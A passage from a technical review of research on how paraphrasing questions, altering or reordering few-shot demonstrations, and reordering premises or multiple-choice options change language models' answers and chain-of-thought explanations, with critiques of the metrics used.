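The 20% figure needs some care because most of these edits did not start as paraphrases. GPT-4o mini was told to rewrite each question with at least one mistake, and the strength 0 edits are those whose mistake turned out not to matter. Each question had only one edited version. A few errors by the judge could also inflate the rate. For instance, if the true flip rate were 10% at strength 0 and 80% at strength 3, a group labelled 0 that contained 15% strength 3 edits would show a rate of 20.5%. Most of the judge's known errors involve the middle of the scale, so mislabelling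 is unlikely to explain the whole result.

After the edited question and its options, the prompt ended with "The single, most likely answer is (", and the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. The model wrote no chain of thought at this stage, so the flip rates describe only answers given without an explanation. As with greedy decoding, a very slight change in probability can flip the chosen letter.

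In a further test, the models wrote a new chain for the edited question before answering, and the flip rates were similar. Writing out the reasoning apparently did little to keep the answers from changing. The test compared only the answers, so it is unknown whether the chains changed more or less often than the answers.

The contrast between question edits and chain edits is also not very surprising, because a chain edit replaces one step and leaves the question and the other steps intact. Some chains, such as the bacon chain, end by naming the chosen option, and a model could copy that letter. In the red giant example, the model kept its original answer although the edited chain pointed to a different one. A low flip rate at strength 0 could therefore mean that a model follows the chain sensibly or that it largely ignores the chain. Le and colleagues advise comparing models only under the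 same type of edit.

Rewording a newer model's own earlier text can change its later decisions. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models judge the risk to each of two things, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water and a phone lying in it, and then asked which to deal with first. In 96 conversations, the researchers paraphrased the models' judgments before asking for the decision. Qwen3.5-27B chose the object at greater risk in 39.8% of cases with the original wording and 38.8% with the paraphrase. For dots3-note-prev, the rate fell from 97.1% to 91.4%.

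Removing the conclusion about which risk was greater lowered the second model's rate to 81.5%. More than a third of that drop could therefore come from the rewording alone, although chance may also have contributed because the models sampled their replies at temperature 1. These are overall rates, so changes in individual choices would cancel out if they went in opposite directions. The result again concerns decisions rather than explanations.

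### Larger models

Romanou and colleagues found mostly small drops in accuracy after paraphrasing. They tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks without demonstrations and let the models reason before answering. The table gives average accuracy on the original questions, on the worst of the three kinds of paraphrase, and on the worst of six word-level edits, such as typos and extra spaces.

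| Model | Original | Worst paraphrase | Worst word-level edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 65.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

GPT-5 is the exception, with a drop of 5.7 points. All three kinds of paraphrase lowered its accuracy by at least 4.5 points, but the effect varied so much between benchmarks that the uncertainty range runs from 0.7 to 12.4. The researchers ran it with minimal internal reasoning, and it might do better with more.

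Llama-3.1-8B did better on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language, or that models may do better on machine-written text. In either case, a test built from machine-written paraphrases would underestimate how much differences in the way people phrase a question affect models.

Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If paraphrasing 100 questions makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, ten answers have flipped but accuracy is the same. Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score detects such changes by measuring how much of the total variation in correctness occurs between versions of the same question.

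Suppose a model always gets 60 questions out of 100 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 unstable questions each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between versions, and the other 80 have none, so the average across all 100 is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or 24%.

The actual scores were around 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. They don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone, because they also cover typos, added quotation marks and other edits. The researchers ran each version only once, so ordinary variation between reruns may account for part of the scores. For this reason, they describe the prompt's share as an upper bound. The scores also exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

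Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure agreement without checking whether the answers are correct. They write k paraphrases of a prompt, get one reply to each by greedy decoding, and calculate the share that gives the commonest reply:

PC@k = (number of times the commonest reply occurs) / k

They call the average over many prompts "semantic stability". If ten versions of the apple question produce 9 six times, 27 three times and 49 once, PC@10 is 0.6. Comparing the replies two at a time would give a lower score, 0.4, because only 18 of the 45 possible pairs agree.

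Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had a semantic stability of 23.8% in one test. In another, with ten paraphrases of each of 50 prompts, it reached 29.6% on arithmetic word problems and 44.0% on factual questions. These values are hard to interpret because the definition of semantic stability does not specify when two replies count as the same. If "9" and "The answer is 9" count as different replies, a model could score badly while giving the right answer every time. Flouro and Chadwick observe that Qwen3-0.6B gave its answers to the arithmetic problems in various formats.

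The researchers work for a company that is seeking a patent on a way of compressing models, and they report that compression raised the result of the first test to 55.9%. But answers can agree and still be wrong. In one of their own examples, the compressed model was asked in ten ways to name the largest planet, and it named the sun six times.

### What happens to the explanations

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, compared the explanations themselves. They took 2,000 American medical questions and made two more versions of each, one that swapped "he" and "she" and one that used "they". They also made versions that left out one of the symptoms or conditions physicians had marked as decisive, which gave about 23,000 questions for each set of pronouns. GPT-4.1 explained its diagnosis for every question, and the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings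 of the explanations for matching cases.

The averages for the three pairs of versions were between 0.84 and 0.86, though the paper's running text gives 0.82. About 5% of the pairs scored below a cutoff of 0.73 to 0.75, depending on the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 200 pairs near this cutoff for each comparison and sorted the differences into four kinds. In some pairs, the explanations treated different symptoms as decisive. In others, the same steps came in a different order, one explanation included a diagnostic or treatment step that the other left out, or only the tone differed. These differences occurred even when the diagnosis stayed the same, so the answer was stable but the explanation was not, as described in the first section.

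The high average is weak evidence that the explanations are stable, because whole-text similarity can miss large differences between steps. The low-scoring pairs are better evidence of instability because people read them, but they don't establish that the pronoun caused the differences. Ghosh and colleagues compared the pronoun versions only with one another and had no resampling baseline, so it is unclear how often GPT-4.1 would shift its emphasis if it received the identical question twice.

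A pronoun can also convey medical information. Shifts in emphasis often accompanied findings such as a history of breast cancer or hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth in women), which a physician would reasonably interpret differently in a man and a woman. Some of the changed explanations may therefore be appropriate responses to a changed case.

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about facts that change over time. They edited the questions in five ways: shuffling the tokens, inserting distracting content, rephrasing, adding "semantic noise", and combining several edits. Only rephrasing clearly aims to preserve the meaning. Shuffling can make a question unintelligible or turn it into a different one, as when "23 minus 20" becomes "20 minus 23".

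Word overlap between the old and new explanations averaged 0.337 after rephrasing the question and 0.331 after shuffling it. Low overlap alone is not alarming, since two wordings of the same step can share few words. But it is suspicious that rephrasing and shuffling had practically the same effect. The overlap may mostly reflect how much this model's wording varies in general, and rerunning the identical prompt might produce a similar value.

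Sahoo and colleagues also report an overall robustness score of 0.73 to 0.74. Up to 0.6 of this score depends only on answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy not falling after the edit, so a model that was wrong about everything both times would still receive 0.6. The share of answers that exactly matched the key was 1.1% before the edits and 1.0% after rephrasing, so it could not have fallen much. The abstract reports accuracy above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

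Romanou and colleagues also studied chains of thought, but only under typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. These edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.38 points with a chain of thought and 2.79 points without one, so the chain offered very little protection. A GPT-5 judge rated the quality of the chains from 0 to 100, and the edits lowered the average by two to three points from about 89. The judge's prompt included the correct answer, which may have influenced the ratings despite an instruction to consider only the reasoning. The ratings also don't measure stability, because two chains that both deserve a score of 89 may solve the problem in completely different ways.

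### How much is due to the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the apparent prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring rules, which is a plausible objection to some of the evidence above. The exact-match score of 1.1% in Sahoo and colleagues' study suggests that their rule may have rejected many acceptable answers. Flouro and Chadwick's low agreement rates may have a similar cause.

The objection is weaker against Le and colleagues' results. Their models chose among lettered options, so a correct answer could not be marked wrong for using a synonym. The flip rate also compares the model's two answers with each other, so it doesn't depend on an answer key. Romanou and colleagues used lettered options too, but they extracted the letter from between prescribed markers, so a reply that put it elsewhere could still be misread.

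An answer can also fail even when the reasoning behind it is sound. When Romanou and colleagues edited the words of programming tasks, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, partly because the models copied the damaged spelling into their programs. A variable called "number", for example, became "numbe r", and such a program does not run even if its logic is right. The drop reflects real failures rather than an artifact of scoring, but it overstates how much the edit disturbed the model's reasoning.

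Word overlap is a rigid way to score explanations, so the low overlap that Sahoo and colleagues found is compatible with identical reasoning in different words. This objection applies less to the comparison of two English paraphrases in the previous section, which used a step-by-step measure that allows for differences in wording.

A more tolerant judge helps with scoring answers but isn't enough for explanations. It can use an answer key to decide whether "nine apples" is as good as "9", but no key determines which chain of thought a model should write. If the judge checks only whether each chain is correct, it would accept two different solutions, and the score would show no sensitivity even though the user had received two different explanations. Detecting the difference requires comparing the steps of the two chains directly, and GPT-5.6 was too lenient at that task in the previous section.

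## Changing and reordering the worked examples in the prompt

An experimenter can reorder the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, replace them, or rewrite their explanations without changing the question. These edits avoid the main problem with paraphrasing, which is that it can accidentally change what the question means. However, the examples are there for the model to imitate, so if its explanation changes when they do, that may be what the user wanted. This justification is weakest when only the order changes, because a new order gives the model nothing new to imitate.

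### What a model can copy from a demonstration

Models seem to copy the answer format of worked examples more easily than anything else in them. Kojima and colleagues gave a model worked examples about everyday knowledge and then asked it arithmetic questions. The examples raised accuracy substantially when the arithmetic questions were multiple-choice, as the examples were, and much less when the questions asked for a number. In both cases, the model did worse than when it was given no examples and told to think step by step.

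In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) wrote puzzles that list who spends time with whom and each person's occupation, then ask a question such as who hangs out with a student. Every demonstration explained its answer in the same form, such as "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, always followed this form in its own explanations but often included facts that were not in the puzzle. Demonstrations can therefore set the format of a model's explanations without making them reliable.

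The style and length of the demonstrations may also carry over. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, found that nine-step demonstrations raised accuracy on complicated word problems and lowered it on simple ones. They suspect a model does worse when the demonstrations have many more or many fewer steps than the question needs.

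The pattern of answers in the demonstrations can also affect the model. If several examples in a row end in "yes", the model may lean towards "yes" on the real question. A later section covers the extreme case, in which every demonstrated answer is "A". Demonstrations can also teach a method of solving the problem. This feature matters most for explanations, but researchers have measured it least.

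### Early measurements

The early studies of order, examples and written reasoning measured accuracy but did not compare the explanations. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA with reasoning written by three co-authors, called Annotators A, B and C. Annotator A explained a set of examples, then B and C wrote their own reasoning for the same examples. The researchers ran each version with the examples in five random orders. The table shows average accuracy ± standard deviation across the five orders.

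| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Word problems (GSM8K) | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 6.5% ± 0.4 | 49.0% ± 2.1 |
| Written by A | 14.3% ± 0.4 | 99.6% ± 0.3 |
| Written by B | 15.5% ± 0.6 | 77.5% ± 7.9 |
| Written by C | 17.6% ± 1.0 | 71.4% ± 11.1 |

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the question is whether it is still heads up.

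The order of the examples made little difference on the word problems, but a large difference on the coin task with B's or C's reasoning. Wei and colleagues think the likely cause is a run of examples with the same answer, which can bias a model towards that answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the order hardly mattered with A's reasoning, which was written for the same examples and answers. A's reasoning counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd, which may have made the model less likely to rely on a pattern in the answers.

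Annotator A also wrote a terser version of the reasoning, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 14.3% to 11.1% but raised it by one to two points on three other sets of word problems. Replacing the examples with three random sets from GSM8K's training data gave 12.6% or 12.7% on GSM8K. All of these variants beat demonstrations without reasoning on the word problems. Whether a model managed a task at all could still depend on the written reasoning. Two researchers could not write demonstrations that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote some that led it to solve the task perfectly.

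Shum and colleagues doubted that order was harmless for other models. They shuffled Wei and colleagues' GSM8K examples ten times and got an accuracy as low as 59.8%, compared with a reported 63.1%. Wei and colleagues obtained the 63.1% from a single order, because they used several orders only for LaMDA, although Shum and colleagues describe it as an average. The 3.3-point gap is therefore between one order and the worst of ten others, so it shows that order can matter but not how much it usually does.

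A year after their puzzle study, Ye and Durrett published a fuller comparison, *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023). They tested an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, with 16 random orders of the same worked examples, and with 16 prompts that kept the examples and answers but changed the reasoning. To get the new reasoning, they had the model explain each example up to 40 times and discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong answer. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy.

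| Dataset | 16 orders | 16 sets of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.0–64.6% | 57.7–66.0% |
| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.8–76.2% | 72.7–78.6% |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7–76.2% | 60.3–80.1% |
| StrategyQA | 70.5–76.8% | 69.8–76.5% |

On every dataset, changing the reasoning gave a wider range than changing the order, although the difference on StrategyQA was very small. The range on e-SNLI was almost 20 points.

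Readers cannot easily tell which explanations will work best. Ye and Durrett searched for combinations of explanations that raised accuracy, and the ones they selected improved it from 62.6% to 66.0% on GSM8K and from 75.2% to 82.8% on e-SNLI. They note that the selected explanations did not necessarily look better to a human reader. On GSM8K, about 97% of the selected explanations were valid, but the originals for the same problems were generally sound too. A user who replaces one good explanation with another could therefore change the model's accuracy without realizing it.

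### Separating order from selection

Changing the examples in a prompt usually changes their order too, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders, which gave 100 prompts. They tested 15 models on 500 questions per dataset. Most of the datasets involve classification, such as assigning news articles to topics, and two involve mathematics.

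Their measure of order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the sets in one order, averaged over the orders. Suppose there were only two sets and two orders:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Set 1** | 70% | 74% |
| **Set 2** | 76% | 80% |

The standard deviation is 2 points within each row, which measures sensitivity to order, and 3 points within each column, which measures sensitivity to selection, so selection matters 1.5 times as much as order.

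In the real data, the averages were 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for selection. The gap was wider in mathematics, with 1.39 for order and 2.20 for selection on GSM8K, and 1.68 and 2.23 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Li and colleagues conclude that order matters roughly as much as selection, and that most research has neglected it.

Their method may even understate the effect of order. They tried to keep the order fixed while changing the set by sorting the mathematics examples alphabetically and applying the same rearrangement to each set. But the third example alphabetically in one set has no particular connection to the third in another, so changing the set also changes the arrangement, and the measured sensitivity to selection probably includes some of the effect of order. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, and the effect of selection alone on GSM8K would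 be the square root of 2.20² − 1.39², or about 1.7 points instead of 2.2.

However, some of the variation may have nothing to do with the prompt. The 100 prompts were all different, so the study has no baseline for how much accuracy varies when the same prompt is rerun. Suppose a model always gives the same answers to 400 of the 500 questions and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Accuracy would then have a standard deviation of 1 point even if the researchers kept rerunning a single prompt, which is a large part of the 1.39 points on GSM8K.

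This matters especially for reasoning models, because their long chains leave more room for variation between runs. Three of the four highest order-sensitivity values came from such models: 3.62 and 2.87 points for two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 2.34 for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. Reasoning before answering clearly did not make these models' accuracy steady, but it is uncertain how much of the variation comes from the order.

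Li and colleagues also looked for good orders by testing 128 of them on a separate set of questions. The order that scored highest on that set usually did nearly as well on the test questions as the best of the 128, so some orders do suit a given dataset better than others. But the best order for GSM8K was about average on MATH, and vice versa, so there seems to be no generally good order for users to adopt.

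### When explanations change along with the demonstrations

Ye and Durrett's 2022 puzzles are more informative about explanations, because a program could check each explanation. An explanation was factual if both of its statements appeared in the puzzle. The program separately checked whether the explanation supported the model's answer. One version of the demonstrations put the explanation before the answer, and the other put it after. The table shows how many explanations passed each check on 250 puzzles.

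| Model | Factual, explanation first | Factual, answer first | Supports answer, explanation first | Supports answer, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2% | 64.0% | 47.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | 59.2% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 96.4% |

All four models wrote less factual explanations when the answer came first, but those explanations supported the answer more often. A plausible reason is that a model that has already written "Mary" can complete the familiar sentence with whatever makes Mary the right answer, even if the puzzle says otherwise. InstructGPT's accuracy was similar in both orders (58.4% with the explanation first and 54.8% with the answer first), so checking only its answers would have missed most of this change.

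Moving the explanation after the answer is a bigger change than reordering examples, because the model then answers before writing out its reasoning. The results also come from a single set of demonstrations per version, and we can't tell from overall percentages how many individual explanations changed. Still, the results show that the layout of a demonstration can affect whether an explanation is true, as well as how it sounds.

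In a small additional test, Ye and Durrett swapped the two sentences in each demonstrated explanation. Accuracy fell slightly, even though a swapped explanation such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle, and Danielle is a student" is as good a reason as the original.

Other experiments damage the demonstrated reasoning more severely. Wei and colleagues replaced it with rows of dots, so that LaMDA would produce dots before its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4%, about the same as with no reasoning. Demonstrations that contained only an equation gave 5.4% on GSM8K. On MAWPS, a set of easier problems, they gave 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for full reasoning and 43.2% for none. At least for this model, the content of the demonstrated reasoning mattered a great deal.

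### Newer models may ignore the content

More recent models seem to depend much less on demonstrations, at least in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on GSM8K and MATH, with an instruction to reason step by step in every prompt. Demonstrations at first appeared to help on GSM8K because the scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer, while models without demonstrations often put their answer in a box, as instructed. Once the researchers scored the boxed answer, most of the stronger models did as well or better without demonstrations.

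The researchers also used the old scoring rule to test which part of a demonstration helped. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each stage, though the phrase "So the answer is" helped somewhat even on its own. With everything masked, accuracy returned to the level without demonstrations. This supports their view that the examples mainly showed the models how to present an answer.

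In another test with the corrected scoring, they damaged the demonstrations by replacing half or all of the words with "XXX", or by shuffling the words. Accuracy barely changed in most cases, especially for the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B. The models can't have been imitating the damaged reasoning closely, since a chain of "XXX" would hardly lead to so many correct answers. This result isn't entirely comparable with LaMDA's failure with the dots, which looks like the opposite. The Qwen2.5 models were instructed to reason step by step and had probably seen many chains of thought in training, while LaMDA had only the demonstrations.

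Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the content of demonstrations. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, were low for the demonstrations. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because small weights on hundreds of tokens can still add up.

The errors suggest that the models do not ignore the demonstrations completely. Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K's 1,319 questions without demonstrations and 182 with eight of them, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. Adding the demonstrations corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, so it changed whether the answer was right on 14% of the questions. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns in other models and suggest that the demonstrations subtly alter a model's reasoning path.

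They did not compare the chains of thought, so it is unclear whether the models used different methods or made different mistakes within the same method. They used greedy decoding, so even a very slight influence could have changed an answer. Irrelevant text of the same length might have changed just as many answers.

The content of the examples still matters for some models and tasks. Llama-2-7B, an older model, and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small one, did better with demonstrations even under the corrected scoring. According to Cheng and colleagues, Ministral-8B sometimes did worse because it adopted the examples' simplified reasoning, so the examples changed its explanation and not only the format. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that adding demonstrations mostly did not change which datasets benefited from a chain of thought. The exception was a task about assigning people to teams, where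 the examples made a complicated final step clearer than the instructions did.

Demonstrations can also supply information that a model lacks. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested over a thousand prompts that asked models to find psychological concepts in people's writing, such as "negative core beliefs", which experts define more narrowly than the general public. The choice of definitions and instructions did the most to bring the models' labels into line with human ones, followed by the choice of examples. Asking for a chain of thought gave small and inconsistent gains. Worked arithmetic examples add little when a model can already subtract, but a model can't apply a term the way a particular team of psychologists does unless the prompt shows it how. This study, too, measured labels rather than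 explanations.

### The same answer by another method

Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal whether a demonstration changes how a model explains a correct answer. A problem in Ye and Durrett's 2023 study is a convenient test case. Honey earns $80 a day and saves whatever she doesn't spend. If she spends $1,360 over 20 days, how much does she save? The original explanation starts by calculating her total earnings. The search selected another explanation, written by the model, that calculates how much she saves each day. Both explanations are valid and give $240.

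Suppose an experimenter puts one of these explanations in a prompt, followed by a new question: "A cafeteria receives 50 apples a day for 5 days and uses 220 of them. How many are left?" A model that copies the demonstrated method would reply as follows.

| Method | Demonstration | Reply to the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Totals first | 20 × 80 = 1,600; 1,600 − 1,360 = 240 | 5 × 50 = 250; 250 − 220 = 30. Answer: 30 |
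| One day first | 1,360 / 20 = 68; 80 − 68 = 12; 12 × 20 = 240 | 220 / 5 = 44; 50 − 44 = 6; 6 × 5 = 30. Answer: 30 |

The two replies reach the same answer but have no equations in common. A reader of the second reply might also wrongly conclude that the cafeteria used 44 apples every day, when 44 is only an average. Both explanations could still be faithful if the model really did switch methods.

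To find out whether a real model behaves like this, the experimenter would run each prompt many times and count how often the model uses each method. Suppose the model starts with a single day in 10% of runs after the totals demonstration and in 70% after the other. Two runs from different prompts would then use different methods 66% of the time, compared with an average of 30% for two runs of the same prompt. The 36-point difference would be the effect of the demonstration on the explanation, and it could occur even if the flip rate were zero.

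## Reordering the facts and options inside a question

A set of facts supports the same conclusions in any order. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, then Ann is taller than Cy, whichever fact comes first. *LGMT* (2026), a set of tests based on formal logic, therefore lists reordering the facts among the edits that should not change a model's answer.

In ordinary language, the order of sentences can affect their meaning. In "Maria has 5 apples. Ana has 3. She buys 2 more", "she" most naturally refers to Ana, but swapping the first two sentences makes Maria the more natural reading. *DIMSUM* (2025) raises this problem for studies that reorder sentences.

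A model has the whole question as input when it starts its reply, so it can use the facts in any order. However, most language models compute their representation of each token only from that token and earlier ones, so the representation of an early fact can't reflect a later one. Each sentence the model writes also becomes input for the next. *DERELAB* (2026) shows this with prompts that contain two related questions. When the researchers swapped the questions, most of the six models became better or worse at one of them, apparently because they had been basing their second answer on their first.

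Suppose the apple question becomes "A cafeteria has 23 apples. It buys 6 more, after using 20 to make lunch." A model that follows the order of the text writes 23 + 6 = 29 and then 29 − 20 = 9. The explanation has the events in the wrong order, but the answer is still right because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't change the result. If the cafeteria had used half its apples for lunch, working in that order would give a wrong answer.

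### Shuffled rules and broken proofs

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this effect. It used logic puzzles containing rules with made-up words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and facts about a person called Alice. The model had to prove a conclusion about her and state which fact or rule it used at each step. A proof counted as correct only if every step was valid, so the study measured the written reasoning as well as the answer.

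The forward order lists the rules in the sequence the proof uses them. The researchers described every other order by its Kendall's tau (the order statistic from an earlier section), which is −1 for the exact reverse and about 0 for an order unrelated to the proof. The table shows results for two of the four models on puzzles that needed 12 rules and contained no irrelevant ones.

| Model and order of rules | Valid proof | Wrongly gives up | Invents a rule | Invents a fact |
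|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, forward | 96.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, shuffled (tau 0) | 82.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, reversed | 84.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, forward | 88.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, shuffled (tau 0) | 65.5% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 21.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, reversed | 57.5% | 1.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% |

GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30% to 2% or less in every other order, and Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 16.5% to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues report that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. If the next rule required a fact that the model hadn't yet proved, the model often stated that fact without proof and carried on.

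With the rules reversed, GPT-4-turbo never claimed that the conclusion was unprovable, but 16% of its proofs were invalid. The conclusion was true in every puzzle, so a test that scored only the final verdict would probably have missed these failures. Shuffling the rules in the same puzzles lowered GPT-4-turbo's share of valid proofs by 14.5 points, so at least 14.5% of its proofs changed from valid to invalid.

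The researchers also reordered the sentences of 220 grade-school word problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. The reordered version mentions the loss last but still says it happened on the way home. All four models got this version wrong, and one subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290.

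These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering. The researchers wrote the new versions with help from a program that tried different sentence orders until one made a model fail. Some of the reordered problems are also harder for people, who have to notice that the last sentence describes an earlier event.

Reordering can also improve a model's answers. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most of the models less likely to commit common human fallacies. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used arguments with one general and one specific premise. Putting the specific one first raised Code Llama 13B's score on one type of argument from 0% to about 80%, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse.

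### Newer models and reasoning models

Shuffling alone had very little effect on the newer models tested in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Jiang and Zhai described a line of 4 to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether one person was in front of another. Reshuffling the names and statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements as well ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

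This result is consistent with the earlier one because a single statement is enough to answer these questions correctly, whereas the proofs in Chen and colleagues' puzzles needed every rule in the chain. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, so if Amy is at the front, any statement that mentions her puts her ahead of someone. As with paraphrases, many answers can also change while accuracy changes little.

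The researchers then varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. They compared each original question with a version that was both reshuffled and rewritten.

| Reasoning effort | Same answer to both versions | Average reasoning tokens, original | Average reasoning tokens, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 96.0% | 1,014 | 1,545 |
| Medium | 98.4% | 1,641 | 2,718 |
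| High | 99.4% | 2,052 | 3,455 |

Reasoning made the answers far more consistent, but the model wrote 50% to 70% more of it for the changed version, so the reasoning differed at least in length even when the answers agreed. Jiang and Zhai did not compare its content, and the extra length may be due to the rewriting rather than the new order. Reasoning also did not always keep the answers consistent. In a separate test with 2,048 people and a different way of presenting the facts, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original questions and 65.0% on the changed ones.

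A model can solve reordered problems even though its internal representations still depend on the order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. For each order, Tao averaged the model's internal representations across the problems, then divided the spread between these averages by the spread among problems in the same order. A high ratio means that the order has a distinct effect on the representations.

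The more accurate models tended to have higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. After Tao allowed for model size, the weakest correlation was no longer clearly different from zero. The study suggests that a stable answer is poor evidence that the model computes it the same way for every order. It doesn't show that tracking the order helps a model, and it didn't compare explanations.

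In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models prompts containing a chain of five rules, a starting fact, some irrelevant rules and a statement that contradicted the chain's second step. They moved only this statement, placing it either before or after the rules. A model scored a point if it answered "Indeterminate" instead of "True" or "False". The seven non-reasoning models scored zero or almost zero in both positions. The table shows six of the nine reasoning models.

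| Reasoning model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 5% |

Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did better when the contradiction came first, so the researchers conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model. Each percentage comes from only 20 prompts, and the difference for each of the last two models in the table is a single prompt. The researchers also generated separate prompts for the two positions, so readers cannot count how many answers changed when the same premise moved.

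The scoring rule is debatable too. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, and the prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. So "True" is not obviously a mistake, although this doesn't explain why the position matters. Islam and colleagues removed the models' reasoning before scoring, so the results don't show whether the reasoning before a "True" answer identified the contradiction.

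### The order of the answer options

It is even clearer that the order of multiple-choice options shouldn't affect a model's answer, since "9 apples" is equally correct next to A or D. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) recounts early work in which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, and suspected that the model was usually uncertain among its top two or three choices. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

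Some of this preference may be for an option's letter rather than its position. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the researchers randomized the options. It also reports that chain-of-thought prompting does not remove such biases.

A modest overall preference for one letter can come from a strong preference on a few questions. Suppose an experimenter shows each question in four orders, so that every option appears once beside each letter. A model that always chooses the same option for a given question will pick each letter 25% of the time. If its choice instead changes with the order on 10% of questions, and it picks A 65% of the time on those, its overall rate for A is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 65%, or 29%. The 4-point excess over 25% is the flip rate (10%) times the excess on the unstable questions (40 points). *Bits or permutations?* uses this relationship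 to separate how often a model's choice changes from how strongly position affects the choice when it does.

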